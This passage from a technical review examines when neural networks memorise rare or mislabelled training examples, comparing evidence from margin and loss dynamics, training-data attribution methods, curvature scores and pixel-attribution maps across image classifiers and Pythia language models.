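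*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) bases a measure on this kind of opposition. The measure is the average margin over training, where the margin is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. In one example, a picture of a bird is labelled "dog". The score for "bird" stays far above the score for "dog" during most of training, probably because correctly labelled birds keep raising it. A correctly labelled picture of a dog that is hard to classify also has a high loss, but its average margin should be larger.

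More recent work finds the same difference in networks pretrained on pictures and captions. To distinguish cases like the two skin images described earlier, *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* counts the network's uncertainty as positive in epochs when its prediction matches the recorded label and as negative in the others. The running total typically starts negative and turns positive for difficult but correctly labelled images, while it usually stays negative for mislabelled ones.

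The opposition also arises when labelling errors aren't random. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found the same switch from predicting true classes to predicting recorded labels in CIFAR-10 images that human annotators had mislabelled.

However, some wrong labels conflict little with the other training examples. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) mislabelled 40% of CIFAR-10 in a way that depended on each image's appearance. They then sorted the 20,000 errors into five groups by when a network learned them. When they trained new networks on the correctly labelled images plus one group at a time, the earliest-learned group did the most damage.

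To see why networks learn some errors early, Yuan and colleagues used the features of a network early in training to compare each mislabelled image's distance from the centre of its recorded class with its distance from the centre of its true class. With 20% label noise, the median ratio of the first distance to the second was 0.83 for errors that the network learned early and 3.92 for the rest. A typical early-learned error is an aeroplane over the sea labelled "ship". A network trained without that picture might well classify it as a ship, in which case its memorisation score would be low despite the wrong label.

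### Learning late and being memorised

The CIFAR-10 photographs in the mixture with MNIST are the clearest reason not to treat late learning as memorisation. The network learned many of them as late as the deliberately mislabelled images because photographs are harder to learn than digits. If any one of these photographs were left out of training, the network would usually still classify it correctly, so their memorisation scores should mostly be low.

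A theorem by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, connects the two quantities in only one direction. Leaving out a term for how stable the training procedure is, it reads:

average memorisation score ≤ κ × average learning time

The constant κ depends on the network and the training settings. Learning time here is the first step at which the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the image, averaged over training so far, falls below a threshold. If κ were 0.01 per epoch, a group of images with an average learning time of 10 epochs could have an average memorisation score of at most 0.1. For a group at 80 epochs the limit would be 0.8, but the true average could still be 0.02. The result therefore rules out high average memorisation only for groups learned early. This conclusion also depends on κ being the same for separate groups, which Ravikumar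 and colleagues assume.

In standard datasets, late learning is still a good guide to memorisation. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* reports that networks tend to learn highly memorised examples later, which agrees with the C-score results. This is probably because most images that are hard to learn in these datasets are also hard to predict from the other images. For any particular image, though, late learning is only a sign that the image is hard to learn.

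Networks usually learn both rare and mislabelled images late, as the late-phase view holds, at least with common training settings. But deliberately mislabelled images are a reasonable model only for rare images that the network confuses with another class, such as an aeroplane photographed against grass that it classifies as a horse. They are a poor model for a rare kind of bird that resembles nothing else in the training set.

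## What training-data attribution shows as training proceeds

Training-data attribution estimates whether a network needed a particular image in its training set to classify it correctly. The epoch at which the network first gets the image right doesn't show this, so attribution should provide the best evidence about when networks memorise. However, many attribution methods give a single number for a whole training run, and researchers have mostly used the methods that track influence over time to study other questions.

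### Scores from thousands of finished networks

The most direct way to compute memorisation scores is to leave out each image in turn and retrain many times. For 50,000 images, getting the standard error below 0.1 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by estimating all the scores from one set of networks, each trained on a random 70% of the images. The estimated score for an image is the average accuracy on that image of the networks trained with it, minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000.

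High memorisation scores were common except on MNIST. About 36% of CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.25. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than the average image, even though some were mislabelled.

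Feldman and Zhang also used the same networks to find which training images help with which test images. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
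| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the long-tail theory predicts. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of these looked very similar but did not come from the same set. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in all the pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

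This is strong evidence that networks memorise rare images and benefit from doing so. But the scores describe finished networks, so they don't show when during training the memorisation happens, and Feldman and Zhang leave the question of how training produces it to future work.

### Adding up gradients over checkpoints

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates influence from the checkpoints of a single run. When gradient descent takes a small step on example i, the loss on example j falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up this quantity over K checkpoints:

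TracIn(i, j) = α₁ ∇ℓᵢ(w₁) · ∇ℓⱼ(w₁) + … + α_K ∇ℓᵢ(w_K) · ∇ℓⱼ(w_K)

For self-influence, i and j are the same example, and each term becomes α‖∇ℓᵢ‖². Pruthi and colleagues ranked training examples by this sum to find mislabelled ones, which tend to have large gradients.

Each term estimates how much another step on the image would lower its own loss, so it is large while the network still gets the image wrong and close to zero once the network has fitted it. Reading the terms as a timeline of memorisation would therefore give the timing almost backwards. Suppose an image's squared gradient length is 1 until the network fits it and 0 afterwards. With one checkpoint per epoch and a constant learning rate α, an ordinary frog fitted after 5 epochs has a self-influence of 5α, and a bobsled photographed from above, fitted after 80, has 80α. The bobsled's higher total comes entirely from the epochs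 before the network memorises it.

In this example the total measures only how long the network took to learn the image. It would be just as high for an image that took as long to learn but whose label the network could have predicted from other images, like many of the CIFAR-10 photographs in the mixture with MNIST.

One example's influence on another can also change sign during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) points out that contributions from different stages could then cancel. For example, a training image that lowers the loss on a test image by 3 early on and raises it by 3 later would have a total influence of zero, although it affected the loss both times.

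TracIn also loses accuracy because it uses the gradient at one point in each step, although the gradient changes during the step. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after each step. The contributions of all the examples and of weight decay then add up exactly to the change in the network's prediction. In practice, the average can use only a finite number of points. With 100 points per step, the decomposition reproduced every classification by three small trained networks, but with 10 it reproduced only 74.8% of the answers of a transformer trained on modular addition.

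### Removing an example from one training run

A more literal approach is to ask what would have happened in a particular run if one example had been missing from one batch. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate this without retraining. If example i is missing at step s and training ends at step T, the loss on a validation example rises by about

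α_s × ∇ℓ_val(w_T) · (I − α_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − α_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓᵢ(w_s)

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. Leaving out example i changes the weights by α_s∇ℓᵢ. Each later step multiplies that difference by the matrix I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the loss on that step's batch. The validation gradient converts the remaining difference in weights into a difference in loss.

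Leaving out a training example changes the network, and later examples reduce that difference most when their gradients resemble the missing example's, because they teach the network much the same thing. If each step on similar data removes 5% of the difference, only about 8% remains after 50 steps. An isolated example has few similar examples after it, so its influence should last longer. This fits Maini and colleagues' finding that networks forget rare, correctly labelled examples more slowly than mislabelled ones.

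Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, which they trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found three periods in how strongly each batch influenced the final model. Influence was very high for the first batches, dropped to a much lower level for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end of training.

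Wang and colleagues explain the late rise by the order of the data, since an example near the end has fewer later examples to make it redundant. The rise could be mistaken for a memorisation phase. The effect of data order is probably weaker in ordinary image training, where the network sees every image again in each epoch, but it would still distort a comparison between early and late presentations of the same image.

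Wang and colleagues also give an example of self-influence changing over time. GPT-2, an older language model, trained for three epochs on Wikipedia articles, including a passage about a military video game, a copy of which served as the test example. After the first epoch, the most influential training passage was one about the history of a war. After the second and third epochs, it was the video game passage itself. The example covers only one passage, and Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to that passage's position in the low-influence stretch of the first epoch, although the change looks like late memorisation.

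### Examples that matter early and late

Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, measure influence within any chosen stretch of training. They compare how much the test loss changes during that stretch with and without a given example. In a preliminary experiment with actual retraining, they removed each of 256 random training examples for one epoch at a time and recorded the effect on the loss. They then sorted the examples into four groups:

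- early influencers, whose effect diminished
- late bloomers, whose effect grew
- stable influencers
- highly fluctuating influencers

Stable influencers were the largest group in all ten combinations of model and dataset, making up 65% to 98% of the examples. With a small neural network on MNIST, they made up about two-thirds.

These effects shrank as the network converged, so Xu and Wu rescaled them within each epoch before looking for trends. A late bloomer's influence therefore grows relative to that of other examples. An example can count as a late bloomer if its effect on the loss halves while most other effects fall by 90%.

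They also divided training into early, middle and late stages, ranked the examples by influence in each stage, and compared the rankings. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the early and late stages.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
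| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On both handwriting datasets, logistic regression's rankings changed about as much as the neural network's, even though logistic regression has no hidden layers in which to build features first and memorise later. This makes it hard to accept Xu and Wu's interpretation of the weak correlations as a sign of distinct learning phases. A simpler explanation, which needs only a single learning rule, is that the gradients of easy examples shrink once the model has fitted them, so the remaining examples account for more of each training step.

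In a more informative experiment, they trained models to tell the digit 1 from 7 with 25 of the training labels flipped (10% of the data), then used the influence from just one epoch to find the flipped labels. With a convolutional network, they found an average of 18.4 of the 25 using the first epoch, 22.2 using a middle epoch and 23.6 using the last. With a fully connected network, the averages were 20.3, 20.5 and 21.3.

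Mislabelled digits therefore had a recognisable effect from the first epoch, and it became more distinct later, at least in the convolutional network. This fits the single-process view better than the view that memorisation starts late. However, the method measures harm to the test loss, and a wrong label can push the weights in a harmful direction long before the network has memorised it.

### Influence at a transition

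If memorisation were a phase in the strict sense, influence should change in a characteristic way at its boundary. Lee and colleagues derive what that change would look like. Their starting point is Bayesian influence, which replaces the single set of weights at a checkpoint with a probability distribution over nearby weights that favours those with low training loss. Giving example i slightly more weight in the training loss shifts this distribution, and the average loss on example j changes at the rate

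influence(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

Here Cov is the covariance of the two losses over the distribution of weights. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the influence is negative, meaning that more emphasis on i lowers the loss on j.

Now suppose the distribution covers two regions, one with the old solution and one with the new. A share π of the probability is in the new region. The covariance is then the average covariance inside the two regions plus a between-phase term:

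π(1 − π) × (change in average ℓᵢ) × (change in average ℓⱼ)

If moving to the new solution lowers the two losses by 2 and 1.5, the product of the changes is 3. At a 50/50 split, the between-phase term adds 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to the covariance, which makes the influence more negative by the same amount. The term adds only 0.14 at 95/5 and about 0.03 at 99/1. The influence should therefore peak midway through the transition and be strongest for the examples whose losses change the most. If one loss falls while the other rises, the term is negative, so an example can go from helpful to harmful.

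The peak isn't guaranteed, because the covariance inside the regions can also change and hide it. A larger gap, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and they have no general proof that gradient descent behaves like one.

The first test of the prediction used a version of the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues. The network learned the features of eight objects in a hierarchy that divides into plants and animals, then divides animals into mammals and birds, and so on. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". When it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" began to hurt it on "sparrow", and this harmful influence peaked as the two groups separated in the hidden layer.

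Two retraining experiments support this. In the first, Lee and colleagues removed "dog" for a whole run, and the loss on the other objects followed a similar pattern to the estimated influence. The published influence curves use the sampling settings that agreed best with this retraining, so some of the agreement comes from selection. In the second, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time. This helped the network most with "cat" at around epoch 6,000, when the estimated harmful influence peaked.

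The linear network follows the same equation throughout training, yet the influence of its training examples still has clear peaks and changes of sign. In the dispute about phases, a peak can therefore show that the network's knowledge changed quickly at some moment, but not that the network began to learn in a different way.

Lee and colleagues found similar changes in language models with 14 million weights. They studied induction, in which a model predicts that the current word or word part will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. As a model learned induction, the influence between the repeated parts of different test sequences rose suddenly, while the influence involving non-repeated parts barely changed.

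They then tested whether the timing mattered by training a model with 3 million parameters and giving induction examples four times their usual weight for 500 steps. When they did this early in training, the model learned induction later than usual or not at all. It learned sooner when they started at step 4,000 or 5,000, in some cases by step 5,000 instead of about step 7,000. Induction is a general skill, though, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with atypical images.

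### Mislabelled images in the loss kernel

Bayesian influence can also measure an example's influence on itself. The covariance of an example's loss with itself is the variance of that loss, so an example has strong self-influence if small changes to the weights make its loss vary a lot. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) calculates these variances and covariances for many images at once.

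Adam and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet until it converged, with 1,000 of the images randomly mislabelled. The average variance was 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a larger variance than a randomly chosen normal one about 96% of the time. Their explanation is that a memorised label depends on very precise weights, while an ordinary label tolerates more change in the weights because it is supported by features that many images share.

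This test used only the trained network, so it doesn't show when the difference appeared. In a separate experiment on normally labelled ImageNet, Adam and colleagues calculated the covariances at several checkpoints. At the start of training, the covariances had almost no structure. By step 710 they roughly separated animals from objects, by step 1,388 dogs formed a cluster, and by step 3,290 many smaller groups had appeared. This supports the usual order from general to specific. But the images came from the validation set, so the network could not have memorised them. Combining the two experiments would show whether the variance of mislabelled or atypical training images rises late.

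### Memorised text in Pythia models

The most detailed attribution of memorisation over time comes from language models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* extends ExPLAIND to the Pythia models, mainly one with a billion weights. It counts a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words), reproduces the next 32 exactly. It compares four groups of 32 sequences: memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, memorised sequences that occur at most five times, and two control groups that the model did not memorise.

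The effect of one part of a training update on the loss for a sequence is the product of three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the loss gradient for the sequence. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the update, so an aligned update lowers the loss. The first two factors followed similar trends in all four groups, while alignment differed most clearly. When the update came from training on the sequence itself, alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorised ones and about 0.18 for the controls.

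From about step 256 onwards, updates from other training data increasingly worked against the frequent memorised sequences, so the model needed repetition to keep them. The alignment between these updates and the rare memorised sequences stayed close to zero, which would explain how the model could retain the rare sequences after only a few occurrences.

The study concludes that much of the memorisation happens during or even before basic generalisation. The loss on frequent memorised sequences diverged from the loss on the controls at about step 256, and the loss on rare ones did so at about step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share for the controls. Performance on a grammar test reached its first plateau only around then.

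For the rare sequences, however, the early gap is probably not memorisation. Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training. If a sequence occurs at most five times, spread evenly over training, the chance that the model has seen it by then is less than 5%, so most of these sequences must have had a lower loss because they were easier to predict from other text. A memorisation score would subtract this advantage, but the test for exact reproduction doesn't. The frequent sequences are better evidence of early memorisation, since the model may have seen some of them many times by step 256.

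The attributions come from simulated updates. Pythia's public checkpoints lack some of the optimiser's internal values, so the researchers estimated these and inserted the sequences into new batches. The results therefore describe the effect a sequence would have had at each checkpoint. The study leaves open whether its findings extend to images or noisy labels.

### Where influence estimates go wrong

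Near-duplicates have low self-influence even when a network has memorised both copies, because either copy is enough to learn the label. Feldman and Zhang's method partly avoids this by removing 30% of the data at random. If a network can learn an unusual label only from the two copies, networks trained without one still have the other about 70% of the time, so each copy's estimated score is about 0.3 instead of zero. With three copies, the score falls to about 0.09. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, so some of its low-scoring images may have been memorised as groups.

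Different methods can give very different answers for the same network. Influence functions, the classical approach, use the gradients and second derivatives at the end of training to estimate the effect of removing an example. For a neural network on MNIST, Xu and Wu found a correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.33 between these estimates and actual retraining, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for their own method. Wang and colleagues also found that influence functions agreed very weakly with retraining on MNIST. An influence function gives an example the same value whether it is missing from one epoch or from all of them, so it can't show when in training the example mattered.

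Attribution methods that retrain only part of a network can miss most memorisation. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but the number of training images with memorisation scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already trained on every image and placed the memorised ones close to others of the same class, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed almost none of its influence.

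The results of covariance methods depend on how the weights are sampled. Adam and colleagues found that, with some settings, noise in the last layer made the losses of all images with the same label rise and fall together. This let them recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network. An apparent influence at an early checkpoint may therefore be unrelated to learning.

### The missing measurement

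None of the studies covered here directly shows the self-influence of atypical images rising late in ordinary image training. The closest is probably the MNIST experiment by Liu and colleagues, who compared networks trained with and without a group of difficult digits. Its results point to an early start, but they concern the group as a whole, not each digit's self-influence.

Feldman and Zhang's design could provide the missing measurement with no additional training runs. Each network would only have to record its predictions for all the images after every epoch. The score at epoch t would then be

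mem(i, t) = P(correct at epoch t when i is in the training set) − P(correct at epoch t when i is left out)

On the late-phase view, the scores of atypical images should stay near zero until the network has learned the general features, and then all rise at about the same time. On the single-process view, the scores should start to rise at different times, depending on how isolated each image is. The interdependence view makes no firm prediction about the order. The probability of the recorded label would be a better measure than the number of correct answers, since a network can make a lot of progress on an image before its most probable label changes.

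Bayesian influence offers a second test of whether a network fits many atypical images in one transition or each in its own. If they share a transition, their losses should fall together, and the between-phase term should briefly make those losses covary strongly, even for images with nothing visible in common, such as a bobsled seen from above and an unusual bee. If each image has its own transition, the variance of its loss may still peak, but the peaks should come at different times and the losses of unrelated images should covary little.

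## What pixel-level measures show as training proceeds

Pixel-attribution maps might show a network first recognising bobsleds by their general shape and later memorising one odd photograph by a detail in its corner. Researchers have tracked these maps and scores calculated from pixel gradients throughout training. These methods are fairly good at finding difficult images, but they rarely distinguish difficulty from memorisation.

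### From a gradient to a map

The simplest map uses the same kind of derivative as training does, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. For an image x and the network's raw score S for a class, the map is

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry in the input gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value increases, so a large positive or negative entry means the prediction is sensitive to that pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses gradients with respect to the outputs of the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map of important regions.

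Some methods produce convincing maps whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by pixel values, still showed the outline of a handwritten digit, and an observer could have mistaken the result for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of that test depend on the task, and noted that the correct map is generally unknown.

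Comparing maps across checkpoints can show when a network begins to use a pattern. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a network learned to classify elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory. Its gradient map was noise after one epoch and had a smooth structure by the fourth.

Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, followed Grad-CAM maps while a network trained on 10 classes of ImageNet photographs. The maps covered most of the main object in the first epochs, then shrank to small details as the gap between training and test performance grew. Bertoin and colleagues ask whether overfitting is the cause. They measured the shrinking on test images, which the network never trained on and so can't have memorised. The maps therefore show that the network came to rely on narrower features in general. When Bertoin and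 colleagues switched off the most important 1% of features for each image during training, the maps stayed broad and test accuracy improved. This links narrow maps to worse generalisation, but not specifically to memorised images.

### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, reduced the comparison across checkpoints to one number per image:

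1. At each of several checkpoints, calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, averaged over the colour channels.
2. For each pixel, take the variance of its gradients across the checkpoints.
3. Average the variances over all pixels.
4. Rescale the result by the mean and standard deviation for the image's class.

If a pixel's gradient is 0.2 at all three checkpoints, its variance is zero. If the gradients are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5, their mean is 0.1 and their variance is (0 + 0.16 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.11. A high score means the network kept changing how it used the image's pixels.

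Agarwal and colleagues calculated the scores separately for the first three and the last three epochs. Early in training, the network made fewer errors on high-scoring images than on low-scoring ones, but late in training it made the most errors on high-scoring images. Images with low late scores tended to have plain backgrounds, while those with high late scores showed objects from unusual angles or very close up, which matches what a person would call typical and atypical. The apples with the lowest early scores were mostly red. This is hard to reconcile with the overall pattern, in which low early scores went with more errors, but it concerns a single class.

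Agarwal and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that easy examples drive the early updates and difficult ones the late updates. The single-process view predicts the same, so the reversal doesn't require a separate memorisation phase. The error rates come from test images, so the reversal reflects difficulty rather than memorisation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it appeared only with a lower learning rate early in training, another sign that apparent phases can depend on the training schedule.

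They tested memorisation more directly by shuffling 20% of the training labels and training until the network fitted all of them. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.85 for images with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, a random image with a shuffled label would outscore a random correctly labelled one about 60% of the time.

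### How curvature is estimated

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how quickly the gradient of the loss, rather than of the class score, with respect to the pixels changes when the image changes slightly. Near an ordinary picture of a frog, the loss should be fairly flat, because slightly different pictures also show frogs. If a network has fitted an isolated label by bending the class boundary around one picture, the loss should change sharply near that picture.

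The full set of second derivatives would be enormous. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the matrix would have more than nine million entries. Garg and colleagues avoided calculating it by adding a tiny random pattern to the image and measuring the change in the gradient:

curvature(x) ∝ average of ‖∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here v is a random list of +1s and −1s, h is 0.001, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The result is averaged over 10 random patterns v at each epoch, and then over all epochs.

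The second average matters because curvature rises and falls during training. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images grew until the network began to overfit, at about epoch 20, and then declined. A classifier with one input and two classes shows why. If p is the probability of the recorded label, and the log-odds of that label change at rate s as the input changes, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss is

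s² × p(1 − p)

With s = 2 and p = 0.5, this is 1. If the boundary sharpens to s = 4 while p rises to 0.9, the value grows to 1.44. But once the network is almost certain, for example with s = 5 and p = 0.999, it drops to about 0.025. A memorised image can therefore have low curvature at the end of training because the network is so confident about it. Growing confidence under a single update rule is enough to produce the peak on CIFAR-100, so the peak need not mark the start of a memorisation phase. On validation images, which training never pushes the network to be confident about, curvature kept rising.

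The 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores, as estimated by Feldman and Zhang, had above-average curvature in every epoch. Just before overfitting began, the curvature from a single epoch matched those scores as well as the cumulative average did. Curvature therefore seems to identify images that a network will have to memorise, partly before it does so. This makes it useful for finding such images but a poor guide to when the network memorises them.

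*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes an even simpler substitute for the memorisation score, an image's average loss over all epochs. Like self-influence in TracIn, this average will be high for any image that takes a long time to learn. Averaging over epochs also makes it even harder to tell when the image was learned.

### How well curvature matches memorisation

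Across all training images, Garg and colleagues found a cosine similarity between curvature and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Curvature took one training run to compute, while the scores took thousands. These similarities are weaker evidence of a relationship than correlations of the same size would be, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 if the standard deviation of each equals its mean. The similarity rose to 0.90 for the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, but these all have high memorisation scores, so a fairly even list of curvatures would give a high similarity in any order.

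Some of the disagreement came from duplicates. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, such as the same picture labelled "girl" and "baby". These images had not stood out in Feldman and Zhang's scores. If two copies were identical, no network could get both labels right, and that alone would keep their memorisation scores well below 1. Curvature does not reveal duplicates that share a label, because they create no conflict.

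Garg and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled some images. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one. The "low confidence" method ranks images by how little confidence the network has in its prediction. Confident learning is an existing method that uses cross-validation to find label errors.

| Dataset and share mislabelled | Low confidence | Confident learning | Curvature |
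|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.842 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.815 | 0.934 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.843 |

Curvature does very well when errors are rare. With 10% of CIFAR-100 mislabelled, it is barely better than low confidence.

A theorem by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, connects curvature to memorisation in one direction:

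memorisation score ≤ curvature / L + c

L is the largest possible loss, and c is the same for every image. High curvature therefore allows a high memorisation score but doesn't guarantee one. Low curvature may not rule out a high score either, because parts of c grow with the number of training images, and a limit above 1 rules out no scores. The theorem also uses the curvature of networks trained *without* the image, which can't have memorised it. Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 groups by memorisation score and found that the highest curvature in each group rose almost linearly with the group's average score, except at the extremes. This supports the general trend, but grouping hides how far individual images depart from it. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly finds that curvature marks a diffusion model's transition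 to memorising but not how often it copies a given image.

### Which parts of an example need memorising

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, attribute the memorisation score to parts of an input. They estimate the score with influence functions and start from a blank version of the example with the same label, which for a sentence is a row of masked tokens. They then move to the real example in 50 small steps and add up how much each token contributes to the score.

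Most of Zheng and Jiang's data were text, including film reviews labelled positive or negative. The parts of an example that contributed most to its memorisation tended to be evidence against its label. In a negative review that begins by praising a film's "tremendous promise", the model had to memorise the praise. As a check, they masked the highest-scoring tokens in the most memorised examples. This reduced self-influence much more than masking random tokens did, until they had masked almost 90% of the text.

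Zheng and Jiang found the same in a smaller test on CIFAR-10. The most memorised cat looked like a frog, and the pixels that needed memorising were around its belly, where the resemblance was strongest. In a dog that looked like a horse, they were on the body, while the head, which was typical of dogs, contributed negatively. Parts that already suggest the right label presumably need no memorising. These pictures are the kind a network confuses with another class, so they give little idea of what it would memorise in a rare bird that resembles nothing else. Zheng and Jiang also show only one picture per class, and their classifier was built on the features of a pretrained network.

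A related method links a prediction on a test image to regions of particular training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) takes the cosine between the loss gradients of the two images and calculates how it changes with each pixel of the training image. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test image of a dog. In this form the method can't measure self-influence. The cosine of a gradient with itself is 1, the highest possible value, so its derivative with respect to every pixel is zero.

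### Shared features that fade during overfitting

A clearer change over time appears in adversarial training, in which a network trains on images slightly altered to mislead it. Accuracy on altered test images often peaks partway through training, then falls even as accuracy on altered training images keeps rising. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, traced this to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

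Researchers measured how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to each class score by multiplying the feature's value by its weight for that class. They then averaged these contributions over the test images of each class and calculated the cosine similarity between classes. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the positive similarities rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Between the best checkpoint and the end, the sum divided by the 90 ordered pairs of classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10, and accuracy on altered test images fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

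Wei and colleagues suggest that wheels help the network at first because they rule out the eight classes other than "car" and "truck". But once the loss is low, the wheels on a car also raise the score for "truck", so the network can reduce the training loss further by relying on them less. Features shared between classes hardly faded when the training labels were probabilities from another network instead of a single correct class.

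The fading fits the idea that general features are replaced by narrower ones late in training. But Wei and colleagues found no fading in ordinary training, where the similarities were much lower and changed little in the later epochs. Their measure also averages over whole classes, so it can't show whether the network memorised any particular image. They include Grad-CAM maps in which the best checkpoint uses most of a car and the last one uses only its roof. They chose these examples from images that the best checkpoint classified correctly and the last one did not, so the maps don't show how common this change is.

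### Brain scans with near-twins in training

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) could test whether memorisation leaves a visible trace in attribution maps because 460 of the 1,600 test images in a widely used collection of brain scans had a near-duplicate in the training set. They reasoned that a network wouldn't need anatomical evidence to classify a scan it had memorised, so more of the attribution should fall outside the brain for these images than for the others.

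On average, 29.1% of the attribution fell outside the brain for scans with a near-twin and 28.1% for the others, a small difference given standard deviations of 19.4 and 14.9 points. Removing the near-twins from the test set also left accuracy almost unchanged. Vangala and colleagues conclude that memorisation did not drive performance on those scans.

This is good evidence against inferring memorisation from maps of these networks, but weaker evidence that maps can't detect it. Vangala and colleagues trained for only 12 epochs with strong augmentation, and they acknowledge that the networks may not have memorised individual scans. The comparison group was also imperfect, because 95.5% of the test scans that they could trace to a patient had another scan of the same patient in the training set. A network could also memorise a scan by the shape of its tumour, and the attribution would then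 stay inside the brain.

### Identical maps, with and without memorisation

A more general problem is that a gradient map can be the same for an example the model has partly memorised and for an input it never trained on. This happens in the four-example model of Chatterjee and Zielinski. Because the model is linear, its map for any input is its list of weights, 0.8 for the shared feature and 0.2 for each private one. Multiplying the map by the input singles out a training example's private feature, but this reveals memorisation only to someone who already knows which features are private, and nobody knows that for a photograph.

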